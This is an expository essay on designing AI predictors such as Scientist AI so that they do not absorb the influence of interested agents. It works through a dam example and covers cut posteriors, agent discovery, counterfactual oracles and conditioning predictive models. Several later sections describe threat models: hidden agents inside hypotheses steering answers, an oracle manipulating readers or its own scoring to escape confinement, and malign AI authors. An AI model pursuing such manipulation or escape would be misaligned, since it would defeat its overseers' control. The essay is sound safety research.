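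All of this depends on sorting the records correctly. A log of water levels is a list of what the operator wrote down, which may differ from the actual levels. If the pipeline files the log as a factual observation, the Predictor treats an entry of "dry" as certain, just as if it had assumed the operator was honest. Bengio and colleagues reduce this danger by treating records as communication acts by default. They still expect occasional errors, and suggest data-quality checks and more abstention in safety-critical uses. They don't claim to rule out attacks on the sorting process.

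The boundary between factual statements and communicated claims is also unsettled. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but Bengio and colleagues classify scientific theories as claims when people communicate them, so the Predictor can doubt the current consensus.

A philosophical objection is that turning claims into true-or-false variables presupposes that contested moral claims have truth values. Bengio and colleagues reply that the dataset contains records such as "this person said that torture is wrong", which are true or false on any view of ethics. They offer no guarantee that the Predictor, when queried about the moral claim itself, will converge on a moral truth, if there is one.

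### Whether factual causes dominate

Bengio and colleagues assume that "x is true" will explain much, although proposing it as an explanation doesn't guarantee this. They expect that, with enough data, the causal models with the most posterior weight will give factual variables a central role.

Bengio and colleagues argue for this assumption from the way claims arise. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a model that includes those causes should predict what people say better than one that treats each statement as an unexplained event. A single fact, such as a compound's having a certain property, can also account for statements by many people in many settings. And facts constrain one another in a way that statements do not, because two people can make contradictory claims but can't both be right. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption a premise that needs empirical validation.

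Even if the assumption holds, a factual variable can be central and have the wrong value. If a dataset contains one report from each of many operators and nothing else, the dam model predicts that 60% of the reports will read "dry". A world where 40% of seasons are wet and every operator is honest would produce the same 60%. The season is the central explanation in both worlds, but the chance of a wet season after a "dry" report is one in six in the dam model and zero in the honest world. Scientist AI's prior favours the honest world because it favours shorter explanations, and that world needs only one kind of operator.

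More data can separate the two. With many years of reports from each operator, a predictor could detect that a fifth of the operators never report a wet season. Floods after "dry" reports would be even stronger evidence, since they are impossible in the honest world. The factual variable gets its value from evidence that the interested party doesn't control, or from patterns in that party's behaviour over time.

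A small experiment shows why consistent falsehoods are the hard case. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors came from a single false rule applied throughout, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter.

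One false rule, built differently, lost to the truth, with the correct solution scoring 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Two further experiments were designed to show that models prefer truth because it compresses better, but they failed to show it. His models had no contextualized data and no latent variable for truth, so the results don't test Scientist AI. They are evidence against relying on the training objective alone to filter out falsehoods that follow a pattern, such as the very simple one of a profit-seeker who writes "dry" every year.

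### Domains that contain only claims

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all text consists of communication acts. The Predictor might learn what factual wording means from thermometer readings and proofs but fail to apply that meaning to history, politics or people's motives, where it has rarely seen a verified fact. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that verified statements would provide little training data for the factual wording.

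Bengio and colleagues reply that, because "x is true" must appear among the explanations, the Predictor gets practice with factual wording in every domain where people make claims, even if nobody has checked those claims. The dataset will also contain real measurements and proofs, and they expect the structure of language to help the Predictor extend the distinction between claims and facts to new subjects.

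This answers the worry about practice but only part of the worry about meaning. Where there are no measurements, a variable called "x is true" might come to mean "respectable sources would say x", which would also explain many statements. Bengio and colleagues respond that the same words recur in translations, contradictions, measurements and claims across many fields, so a variable with an unintended meaning would fit the data as a whole less well and need a longer description. They concede that skill with language doesn't by itself guarantee the intended meaning. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named drift in the meaning of latent variables, which he said he "can't completely rule out".

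The difficulty is greatest for variables that describe agents. Rain gauges can fix the meaning of "the season is wet", but no instrument measures whether an operator wants profit. When a variable's meaning is this weakly supported, Bengio and colleagues recommend that the Predictor express uncertainty or abstain.

Bengio and colleagues propose tests that bear directly on the objection. One is to ask about the same claim in factual and communication-act wording and check whether the answers differ as they should. Another is to use factual wording for kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as claims. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data to get evidence about the method, although they don't intend the Predictor itself to start from an existing model.

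No published experiment appears to have tested contextualized training yet. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The closest method with reported results is metadata conditioning, which puts each document's web address in front of its text during pre-training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that this made training more data-efficient and let users steer a model by adding a suitable address to the prompt. The method gives the model each document's source, but no variable for whether the source was right. Standard pre-training omits the source, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that ordinary language models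 have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

Existing models also use reliability information in prompts unevenly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a source of stated accuracy. Both moved substantially towards the hint even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance level, or 0%, where a Bayesian would move away from it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), raising a source's stated reliability from 20% to 90% raised the rate at which Gemma adopted the source's wrong answers from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little. These results suggest that labelling a source is not enough to make a model weigh it correctly. They are only weak evidence about whether training on contextualized data would work, because these models never had such training.

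### Cutting a distrusted source off

The approaches so far require the predictor to model the author's motives. If that model is badly wrong, the predictor may do better not to let the author's evidence affect its estimate of the target quantity. Statisticians call this method *cutting feedback*.

The method divides a model into parts called modules, each with its own data. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) sets out the two-module version that the statistician Martyn Plummer defined in 2015. Let z be the trusted data and w the distrusted data. Let φ be the quantity that both modules share, and η whatever belongs only to the distrusted one. The ordinary posterior is

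p(φ, η | z, w) = p(φ | z, w) · p(η | φ, w)

and the *cut posterior* is

p_cut(φ, η | z, w) = p(φ | z) · p(η | φ, w)

The cut changes the ordinary posterior only by stopping the distrusted data, w, from informing φ. Ordinarily, p(φ | z, w) is proportional to p(φ | z) multiplied by a feedback term, ∫ p(w | φ, η) · p(η | φ) dη, which is the probability of w given φ. The cut drops this term, but uncertainty about φ still carries forward into η.

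At the dam, z could be a weather service's long rainfall record, which gives a 0.5 probability of a wet season. The operator's report is w, the season is φ and the operator's goal is η. The feedback term is the probability of a "dry" report, which is 0.2 in a wet season and 1 in a dry one. Including this term lowers the probability of a wet season to 1/6, as before. Without it, the probability stays at 0.5 and the flood risk under the council's policy is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the same as if there were no report.

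Unlike ignoring the report, the cut still lets the report inform beliefs about the operator. If the season is wet, only a profit-seeker would have written "dry". If it is dry, either type of operator would have written "dry", so the probability of a profit-seeker stays at 0.2. Since the cut holds the two seasons equally likely, the probability of a profit-seeker becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1/3 in the full posterior. For the current operator, the flood risk is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, three times the correct figure. A cut protects the estimate of the season but can distort estimates that combine the season with the operator's goal.

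The value of the cut depends on how accurate the predictor's model of the operators is. If the model is correct, the cut discards useful evidence. But suppose that protective operators have also started writing "dry" every year, perhaps to avoid alarming the town, and the predictor doesn't know. The report is then worthless, and the right probability of a wet season is 0.5. The cut gives that answer, while the full posterior still gives 1/6, which would lead the council to put its flood risk at a third of the true value.

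*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Carmona and Nicholls developed semi-modular inference, a compromise that reduces the influence of the distrusted data. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends this compromise to models with many modules, so an analyst can limit the influence of each doubtful part separately.

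Cuts are common in applied statistics, though they aren't always called cuts. Analysts often fill in missing data with one model and then run a regression on the completed data. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures* (2025) notes that this can be read as a cut, because uncertainty about the missing values affects the regression but the regression can't revise those values.

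Cut posteriors pose a problem for Scientist AI because they differ from the posterior the Predictor trains towards. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) notes that the full posterior for the shared quantity differs from the one based on trusted data alone, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate* says that cut-model inference "is not Bayesian inference". Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the full posterior. An answer of 0.5 where the full posterior gives 1/6 would therefore count as inaccurate, and the Predictor would not return cut answers by default.

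A designer could still assemble a cut posterior from ordinary queries, because each of its factors is an ordinary conditional probability. Software could first query the Predictor about the season without mentioning the report, then about the operator's goal given the season and the report, and multiply the answers. This works only if the report reaches the Predictor as part of a query. If the report was in the training data, it has already influenced every answer, and removing that influence would require retraining the Predictor without the report.

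## Theory: locating the agent and choosing what replaces it

The dam model already included a diagram showing the operator, a list of possible goals and two actions the operator could take with the gates. A predictor that learns its own model from data has no such diagram, so a designer who wants to intervene on an agent in that model has to find the agent and choose what replaces it. The predictor's answer also depends on whether other people respond to the change, and on how anyone still making decisions would behave in conditions that may never have occurred before.

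### Finding the agent

The dam operator is an agent by Carey and colleagues' test because they would run the gates differently if releasing water had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this test into a formal definition that experiments can check. Its main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, it will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

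To express this in a causal model, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables. The ordinary variables describe a single trial: which way the mouse goes, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism variable to the decision rule means that changing the cheese's likely location changes the rule.

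Experiments on the mechanisms can then identify decisions and goals. The mouse's direction is a decision because the rule for choosing it responds to where the cheese tends to be, and stops responding if the direction no longer affects where the mouse ends up. Getting the cheese is a goal because the rule responds to it even though it affects nothing else in the model. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

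The same experiments would work on a dam. If the council built a flood wall so high that the town could never flood, a protective operator would lose the reason to release water, while a profit-seeker would keep holding it. If water became worthless, only the profit-seeker would have a reason to change. But the dam model has no variable for the value of water. No change to the weather or to the causes of flooding would alter a profit-seeker's rule of "always hold", so the test would classify the operator the same way as the rock. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts as a decision depends on which other variables the model includes.

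The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions. These include that agents always choose optimally, and that experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule and let the agents know. Such replacements are feasible in a software simulation but not with a river or a company. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal. If a robot and the human it assists work towards the same objective, the procedure identifies them as a single agent, so a designer who wanted to remove only the robot's influence would not find the robot listed separately.

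An agent's boundaries are also partly a matter of choice. A thermostat would not change its behavior if its heater began to cool the room, so it fails the test. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems the same way. The system's policy no longer adapts once training stops, but the training process does. A predictor could set such a system's next action and still leave in the influence of its developers, who may retrain it if they dislike the results.

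### Measuring goal-directedness without mechanism variables

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. They draw essentially the same mouse model with and without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and Everitt, who wrote the paper with two others, also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

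Kenton and colleagues had offered a partial answer. In repeated trials, a change to a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one trial. An experimenter can use this difference to tell mechanisms from ordinary variables. It helps less with a predictor's learned model, where nobody has run the trials and the variables are unlabeled.

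The alternative from MacDermott and colleagues needs only an ordinary causal model. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal. For each level of success the system could achieve, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose the policy that best predicts what the system does. The score is the average log probability this policy assigns to the system's behaviour, minus the average under random guessing.

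Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Any system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

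Applied to the dam, the measure shows how much depends on the choice of target variable:

| Policy | Score for whether the town floods | Score for how much water stays in the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Protective operator | 0.35 | 0 |
| Profit-seeker | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Gates rusted shut | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The protective operator gets only half the maximum in the first column because the goal of preventing floods explains their actions only in wet seasons. The profit-seeker gets the same score because they always hold water in wet seasons, as someone who wanted a flood would, and the measure scores working reliably against a goal the same as working reliably towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that would make such scores negative. The second column shows the profit-seeker's real aim, but only if someone thought to include the reservoir.

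The last row is a more serious problem. Under normal conditions, a rusted gate behaves just like a profit-seeker, so a measure based on that behaviour cannot tell them apart. Changing the price of water would reveal the difference, since only the profit-seeker would respond. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure may not carry over to new conditions, and suggest that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish real goals from apparent ones. A designer would therefore want to use the measure to find possible agents, then test whether they adapt when conditions change.

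Neither is ready for a large learned model. The goal-directedness measure requires running different policies in the environment, so it can't be computed from records alone. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where the score for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09 as the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%. They warn that the computation may be intractable in larger settings.

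### Choosing the replacement

Suppose the designer has found the operator and wants the flood risk without the operator's influence. The gates still have to be open or shut, so something else must set them. Each row below shows the flood risk with the current operator removed, and the answers differ by a factor of six.

| What replaces the operator's choice | Probability of flooding |
|---|---|
| Gates always shut | 0.30 |
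| Gates open in a random 40% of seasons, as often as now | 0.20 |
| A coin flip each season | 0.175 |
| Another operator from the same population | 0.10 |
| An operator who wants to protect the town | 0.05 |
| Gates always open | 0.05 |

The result of the coin flip depends on how the designer lists the options. If the gates also had a half-open setting that protected the town just as well as the fully open one, choosing at random among the three settings would give 1/3 × 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.13, even though nothing about the river or the town would have changed. The coin flip may still look neutral because it favours neither action, and MacDermott and colleagues use random choice as the zero point of their scale for a similar reason.

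The choice can also carry a value judgement, most clearly when measuring harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines the harm of a decision as the average amount by which people would have been better off under a baseline decision, with cases where they would not have been better off counted as zero. In the dam model with one shared U, if a dry season counts as 1 and a flooded one as 0, holding water causes harm of 0.25 per season relative to releasing it, because a quarter of seasons are wet ones that flood with the gates shut and would have stayed dry with them open. If the baseline is holding, then holding causes no harm, however often the town floods.

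A company that owns the water may consider it normal to hold it, while the town may think it is owed a release. A causal model can be used to compute the consequences of either baseline, but a law, contract or custom has to determine which one applies. A guardrail also needs a baseline when an AI agent proposes a software patch that fixes a serious bug but sometimes crashes the machine. The patch may be better than leaving the bug alone but more harmful than the patch a careful engineer would write.

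Often the question specifies the reference value. The engineer asks about a rule that keeps the gates shut, and the council asks about its own staff, so using those policies is not arbitrary. But someone may ask for an answer "without the operator's influence" and have no replacement in mind. A single number would then depend on a choice of replacement that the person didn't make and couldn't see, so a predictor could instead give the range, 0.05 to 0.30, or ask which replacement the person means.

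### When other people respond

A common assumption in causal machine learning is that intervening on one mechanism leaves all the others unchanged. This is reasonable for rivers, but the other mechanisms may include people who would change their behaviour if they knew about the intervention. Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for an agent's decision rule.

Suppose the town has an emergency crew. If the crew learns that the gates will stay shut, it piles up sandbags, which halves the chance of a flood in a wet season from 0.6 to 0.3. The engineer's do(hold) then gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the crew doesn't know, the answer is still 0.30.

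*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for this called causal games. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions, and it leaves open how agents make those decisions until they have chosen their policies. An intervention can therefore come before or after the agents choose. They can take a *pre-policy* intervention into account when choosing. After a *post-policy* intervention, they keep the policies they already chose, which may no longer suit the situation. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable and a post-policy one on an ordinary variable.

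The engineer is proposing a standing rule, so the crew will hear about it, and 0.15 is the right answer. The earlier 0.30 applies to a single season in which the operator holds the water and tells nobody.

Responses can also make things worse. If everyone knew the gates would always stay open, the town might disband the crew, and the chance of a flood in a wet season might rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Rule for the gates | Nobody else knows | Everyone knows in advance |
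|---|---|---|
| Always shut | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Always open | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Shut gates are six times as risky as open ones in the first column but only one and a half times as risky in the second. If the council used the first column to compare the policies, it would greatly overestimate the benefit of keeping the gates open.

Some people hear about a change and others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where each agent responds only to the interventions it can see. Suppose a mill owner upstream can open a side channel. This lowers the chance of a flood behind shut gates in a wet season from 0.6 to 0.2. The chance of a flood under do(hold) is 0.15 if only the crew hears about the rule, and 0.10 if only the mill owner does.

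If both hear, there may be no single answer. Each might prefer to leave the work to the other, in which case the crew acting alone and the mill owner acting alone are both stable. A causal game doesn't by itself determine which will happen, so Hammond and colleagues ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of policies in which no agent would do better by changing its own. In this example, "the risk is below 0.30" holds in every equilibrium, but "the risk is 0.15" does not.

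The economist Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in 1976. He argued that models fitted to data from one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. In the usual example, past data may show lower unemployment when inflation is high. But if a government keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the relation no longer holds. Someone would make the same mistake by using past seasons, when the crew had no warning, to estimate the danger of shut gates under a rule that the council announces.

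The agent may also change its behavior when the designer removes its influence from the answer. Suppose insurers start setting premiums from the answer to do(hold). Releasing water then no longer lowers the operator's premium, so an operator who released it only for that reason will stop. The town becomes less safe, even though the insurers' answer is free of the operator's influence.

### Inferring behaviour in new conditions

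The figure of 0.15 rests on the assumption that the crew would pile up sandbags if it knew. If nobody has ever warned the crew in advance, the records contain no example of it doing so. A designer who sets an agent's action doesn't have to predict that agent, but still has to predict everyone who responds. A designer who intervenes on a goal must also know how someone with that goal would behave.

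Bellot and colleagues work out how much past behaviour can reveal about future choices under generous assumptions. They consider an AI system that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. This model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the system's original environment, a property they call grounding. An observer can see the results of each decision there but can't see inside the model. They ask whether the observer can rule out any decision after the environment changes.

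In their example, the system picks one of two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. Then a second drug gives every patient high blood pressure. It might seem obvious that the system will now prefer treatment 1. But the observer has no evidence about how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure was high, and doesn't know what the system expects. In the worst case for treatment 1, the system expects it to fail for all of them and treatment 0 to succeed for all of them. Its expected advantage is then

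P(high, success | treatment 1) − P(high, success | treatment 0) − P(not high) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

The worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. Either treatment could be the worse one, so the observer can't rule out either. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of bound is tight, meaning that whenever it doesn't rule out a decision, different internal models fit all the evidence but lead to different choices.

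The bound also shows that an observer can rule out treatment 0 if the new conditions were already common before the change. If a share p of patients originally had high blood pressure and the success rates stayed the same, the worst case for treatment 1 would be p − 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds.

Other assumptions move the bounds. The worst cases for treatments 1 and 0 fall to −0.55 and −0.88 if the system's model of the original environment is slightly wrong, and to −0.64 and −0.82 if the system pursues a goal that only roughly matches the one the observer measures. Evidence from several environments narrows the range. If the observer and the system know only that some mechanism has changed, not how, then no past behaviour rules anything out.

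These are limits on what behaviour alone can establish, and a predictor usually has other evidence, such as the crew's training manual or what crews did in other towns. Without such evidence, the answer comes from the prior, as it did for releases in a dry season. A predictor that considered the crew equally likely to use sandbags or do nothing after a warning would put do(hold) at 0.225, halfway between the values for the two cases.

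### Agents the model does not name

So far the agents have been people inside the world that the model describes, but a hypothesis could also contain an agent that produces the predictions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this could happen to an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and favours short ones. Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent life appears. The inhabitants might work out that a predictor is using part of their universe as a forecast. They could then make that part match the predictor's data until the predictor relied on it, and change the forecast when an answer mattered to them.

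A simpler version can arise at the dam. One hypothesis is that rain and gates determine floods, and another is that someone who knows the dam well writes all the records and chooses each entry. Both may fit the past equally well. Setting the gates to "release" removes the operator's choice under both hypotheses, but under the second, the hidden author still decides whether the next entry reads "flood", so the author's purposes still affect the answer. The detection methods above would help only if the model had a variable for the author.

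Finding the author would not solve the problem either. In the ordinary hypothesis, deleting the operator's policy leaves a mechanism that turns rain and gate settings into floods. In the other hypothesis, everything passes through the author, so deleting the author also removes whatever determines whether the town floods. The designer would have to discard that whole hypothesis and rely on the others, which is safe if they have nearly all the weight.

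The 2025 Scientist AI proposal uses a prior that favors hypotheses without agents. The prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit of description, and describing an agent takes extra bits. If it takes 10, the hypothesis with the agent starts with 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of the probability of the version without it.

At that weight, a hidden agent can do little directly. If the probability of harm is 0.20 under the ordinary hypothesis and zero under the hidden agent's hypothesis, the average is 0.1998. The agent could more easily cause false alarms, because a weight of about 0.001 is enough to push a tiny estimate over a very strict threshold. False alarms would make a guardrail annoying to use but would not let harmful outputs through.

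But the weight may not stay at 1/1,024. More data doesn't reduce it if the agent predicts as well as the ordinary hypothesis, and increases it if the agent predicts better. If the agent gave each observation a probability only 1% higher than the ordinary hypothesis did, it would make up the 10 bits after about 700 observations. This is a real possibility for a predictor with limited computing power, because its ordinary hypotheses are often approximations.

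The penalty also applies to each hypothesis separately, but the answer depends on their total weight. There are 1,024 ways to add 10 bits to a description. If every one of them described a hidden agent, together they would weigh as much as the ordinary hypothesis. If they all predicted zero harm, the estimate would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. In practice, most additions would describe nothing useful, and the effects of agents with different aims would partly cancel out, but the number of such hypotheses matters as much as the length of each.

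Unusual queries are another weak point. Suppose a query assumes a context to which the ordinary hypothesis gave a probability of one in a million and the hidden agent's hypothesis gave one in a hundred. Conditioning on that context multiplies the agent's relative weight by 10,000, from 1/1,024 to about ten to one in the agent's favour. The drawback for the agent is that it loses about 1% of its weight every time the context could have arisen and didn't. A guardrail may well face such queries, because it has to judge unusual actions.

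Christiano's argument also challenges the assumption that including an agent adds bits to a hypothesis. His agents live in a different universe, whose rules may be simpler than ours. An ordinary hypothesis has to specify where in the world the predictor's data comes from, whereas the agents could work that out for themselves. If the hypothesis containing them were 10 bits shorter than the ordinary one, the same formula would favour it by 1,024 to one. The comparison also depends on the language in which the predictor writes its hypotheses, and the Scientist AI proposal treats the choice of that language as an open question.

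The proposal's better reply to this version of the argument is that simulating a universe until civilizations appear would take far more computing power than any real predictor has. According to the proposal, a predictor with limited resources would probably underestimate how well hypotheses that need this much computation fit the data, and so give them less weight. The 2026 papers add a formal safety bound.

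Computational requirements offer less protection against the hypothesis of a hidden author at the dam. A predictor trained on contextualized text already has detailed models of people who write with a purpose, because it needs them to interpret what those people wrote. The hypothesis that such a person wrote all the records can reuse those models, so it needs few extra bits and little extra computation.

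## Design proposals: which influence they remove

Published designs for safer predictors mostly change either the predictor's own answer or that answer's effect on the people who read it. They don't try to remove the influence of an agent like the dam's operator.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which the oracle is far more intelligent than people, wants to escape its confinement, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. They designed the *counterfactual oracle* to be useful even in that case.

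Each time the oracle answers a question, there is a small chance of an *erasure*, in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read the answer, so it gets no reward for tricking them.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², under which reporting the expected value of F earns the highest expected score. The oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

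This method conditions on an erasure. Erasures happen at random and so are not evidence of anything else, which means that conditioning on one gives the same answer as causing one by intervention. Conditioning misled the insurer at the dam because shut gates were evidence of dry weather.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with no published prediction earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

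An investor who wants to know what the company will earn gets the wrong number from this oracle. For warnings, though, an answer that assumes no one will read it is often the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A flood forecast of 0.30 has served its purpose if the emergency crew responds with sandbags and the risk falls to 0.15.

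Erasure removes only people's reactions to the answer. The investors' other motives still affect the figure of 6, and so do any preparations people make before the oracle answers. The dam operator who releases water while the insurers run their queries acts before anyone knows whether there will be an erasure, so the oracle's answer still reflects the release.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so at an erasure rate of 1% it needs an average of 100 questions for each one that is scored. When an answer is erased, someone must still make the outcome observable. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must test the treatment without having seen the oracle's answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle could anticipate that they would read the second one's forecast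 of 6, and would answer about 7.8. Finally, the design assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring.

Two later papers express the same idea in causal diagrams. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The oracle's reward depends only on the second copy, so it has no incentive to influence the first. In the design from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so users don't have to lose any real answers. But the records may then contain no unread answers to learn from, the same problem as with the dam's unopened tunnel.

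Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, leaves the answer's influence in place but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. The design suits questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### Conditioning on a world without dangerous AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different influence, that of AI systems that might have written the text being predicted. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what its data-collection process would record, as one might predict the next frame from a camera. The prompt is evidence that certain text exists, and the model predicts what text would accompany it. If an AI system might have written that text, a good predictor will predict what the AI would write. The result could be dangerous if that AI was malign,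 even though the predictor has no goals of its own.

Their preferred remedy is to condition the model to predict people doing difficult work in the absence of AIs. This changes the source of the text from AI authors to human ones. The human authors' goals still influence the answer, as intended, because the user wants their work.

The problem is that conditioning on the absence of AI also changes the predictor's beliefs about what caused that absence. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this kind of backward inference with buried treasure. If someone will dig it up in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday. To see how much this can matter, suppose a predictor considers three possible histories of the next decade.

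| History | Probability | Chance of no powerful AI | Probability given no powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| A strict treaty | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| A war that destroys chip factories | 0.02 | 1 | 0.16 |

Conditioning on a world without powerful AI raises the probability of the war from 0.02 to 0.16. Suppose the user wants to know whether anything will seriously disrupt medical research, and the chance is 0.9 in a war and 0.1 otherwise. The answer rises from 0.116 to 0.228, and the user may not realize that the higher chance of war is the reason. An intervention on the existence of AI would leave the probability of war at 0.02, but a prompt can only supply an observation. An intervention would also need a reference value, such as what the engineers who would have built the AI do with their time.

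A prompt also can't directly establish facts about the world, because, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, users can condition only on what the "camera" would record. A prompt may show that a news site reported the absence of dangerous AI, but the predictor still has to account for the possibility that the report is mistaken or fake.

Asking for impressive work makes this worse. A full solution to a hard research problem is unlikely to appear today, so a predictor conditioned on one appearing may infer a strange cause, such as a malign superintelligence deceiving everyone. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden AI exists, and that it would publish a convincing solution with probability 1 in 10, while people working alone would do so with probability 1 in a million. Given a convincing solution, a hidden AI is then about 100 times as likely as people to be the author. Stating in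 the prompt that a person wrote the solution helps little if the hidden AI would also claim this.

Hubinger and colleagues mention a milder possibility, that the predictor infers that human research is simply further along in the imagined world. They also suggest filtering the training data to remove whatever makes the condition implausible, or attaching a date and web address to every document so that users can request text from a reliable source with a future date. A later date makes the solution less surprising but also makes powerful AI more likely to exist. They are undecided about whether to ask about the present or the future.

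Hubinger and colleagues' trials with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, show that a prompt may give little control. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an announcement of a full solution, but they could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at one.

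### Hypotheticals that contradict the data

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal for Scientist AI addresses the influence of the predictor's own answer. A user can ask how likely a future event is, assuming that the answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. If a query has to mention the AI, the user can stipulate that the AI is disconnected from its environment.

Bengio and colleagues warn that such a hypothetical must not contradict the training data. Suppose the data record that insurers raised their premiums because of a forecast the predictor made last March, and a query stipulates that this forecast affected nobody. The context then has probability zero, so any answer between 0 and 1 satisfies the training objective equally well. They worry that a hidden agentic process could exploit this freedom to choose answers that influence the world.

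Given a full causal model, Pearl's three-step procedure could still answer this question, because it disconnects the premiums from the forecast without contradicting the records. Conditioning on the hypothetical is what leaves the answer undetermined.

A hypothetical can also mislead even when it is consistent with the data. Suppose people fail to read 1% of flood forecasts in seasons without a flood but 10% in seasons with one, because floods cut the power to the office. If the flood risk is 0.10, the probability that a forecast goes unread is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019, and the probability of a flood given an unread forecast is 0.01 / 0.019 = 0.53. If a query only stipulates that the answer goes unread, the prediction will depend on the likely reasons nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by making erasures random.

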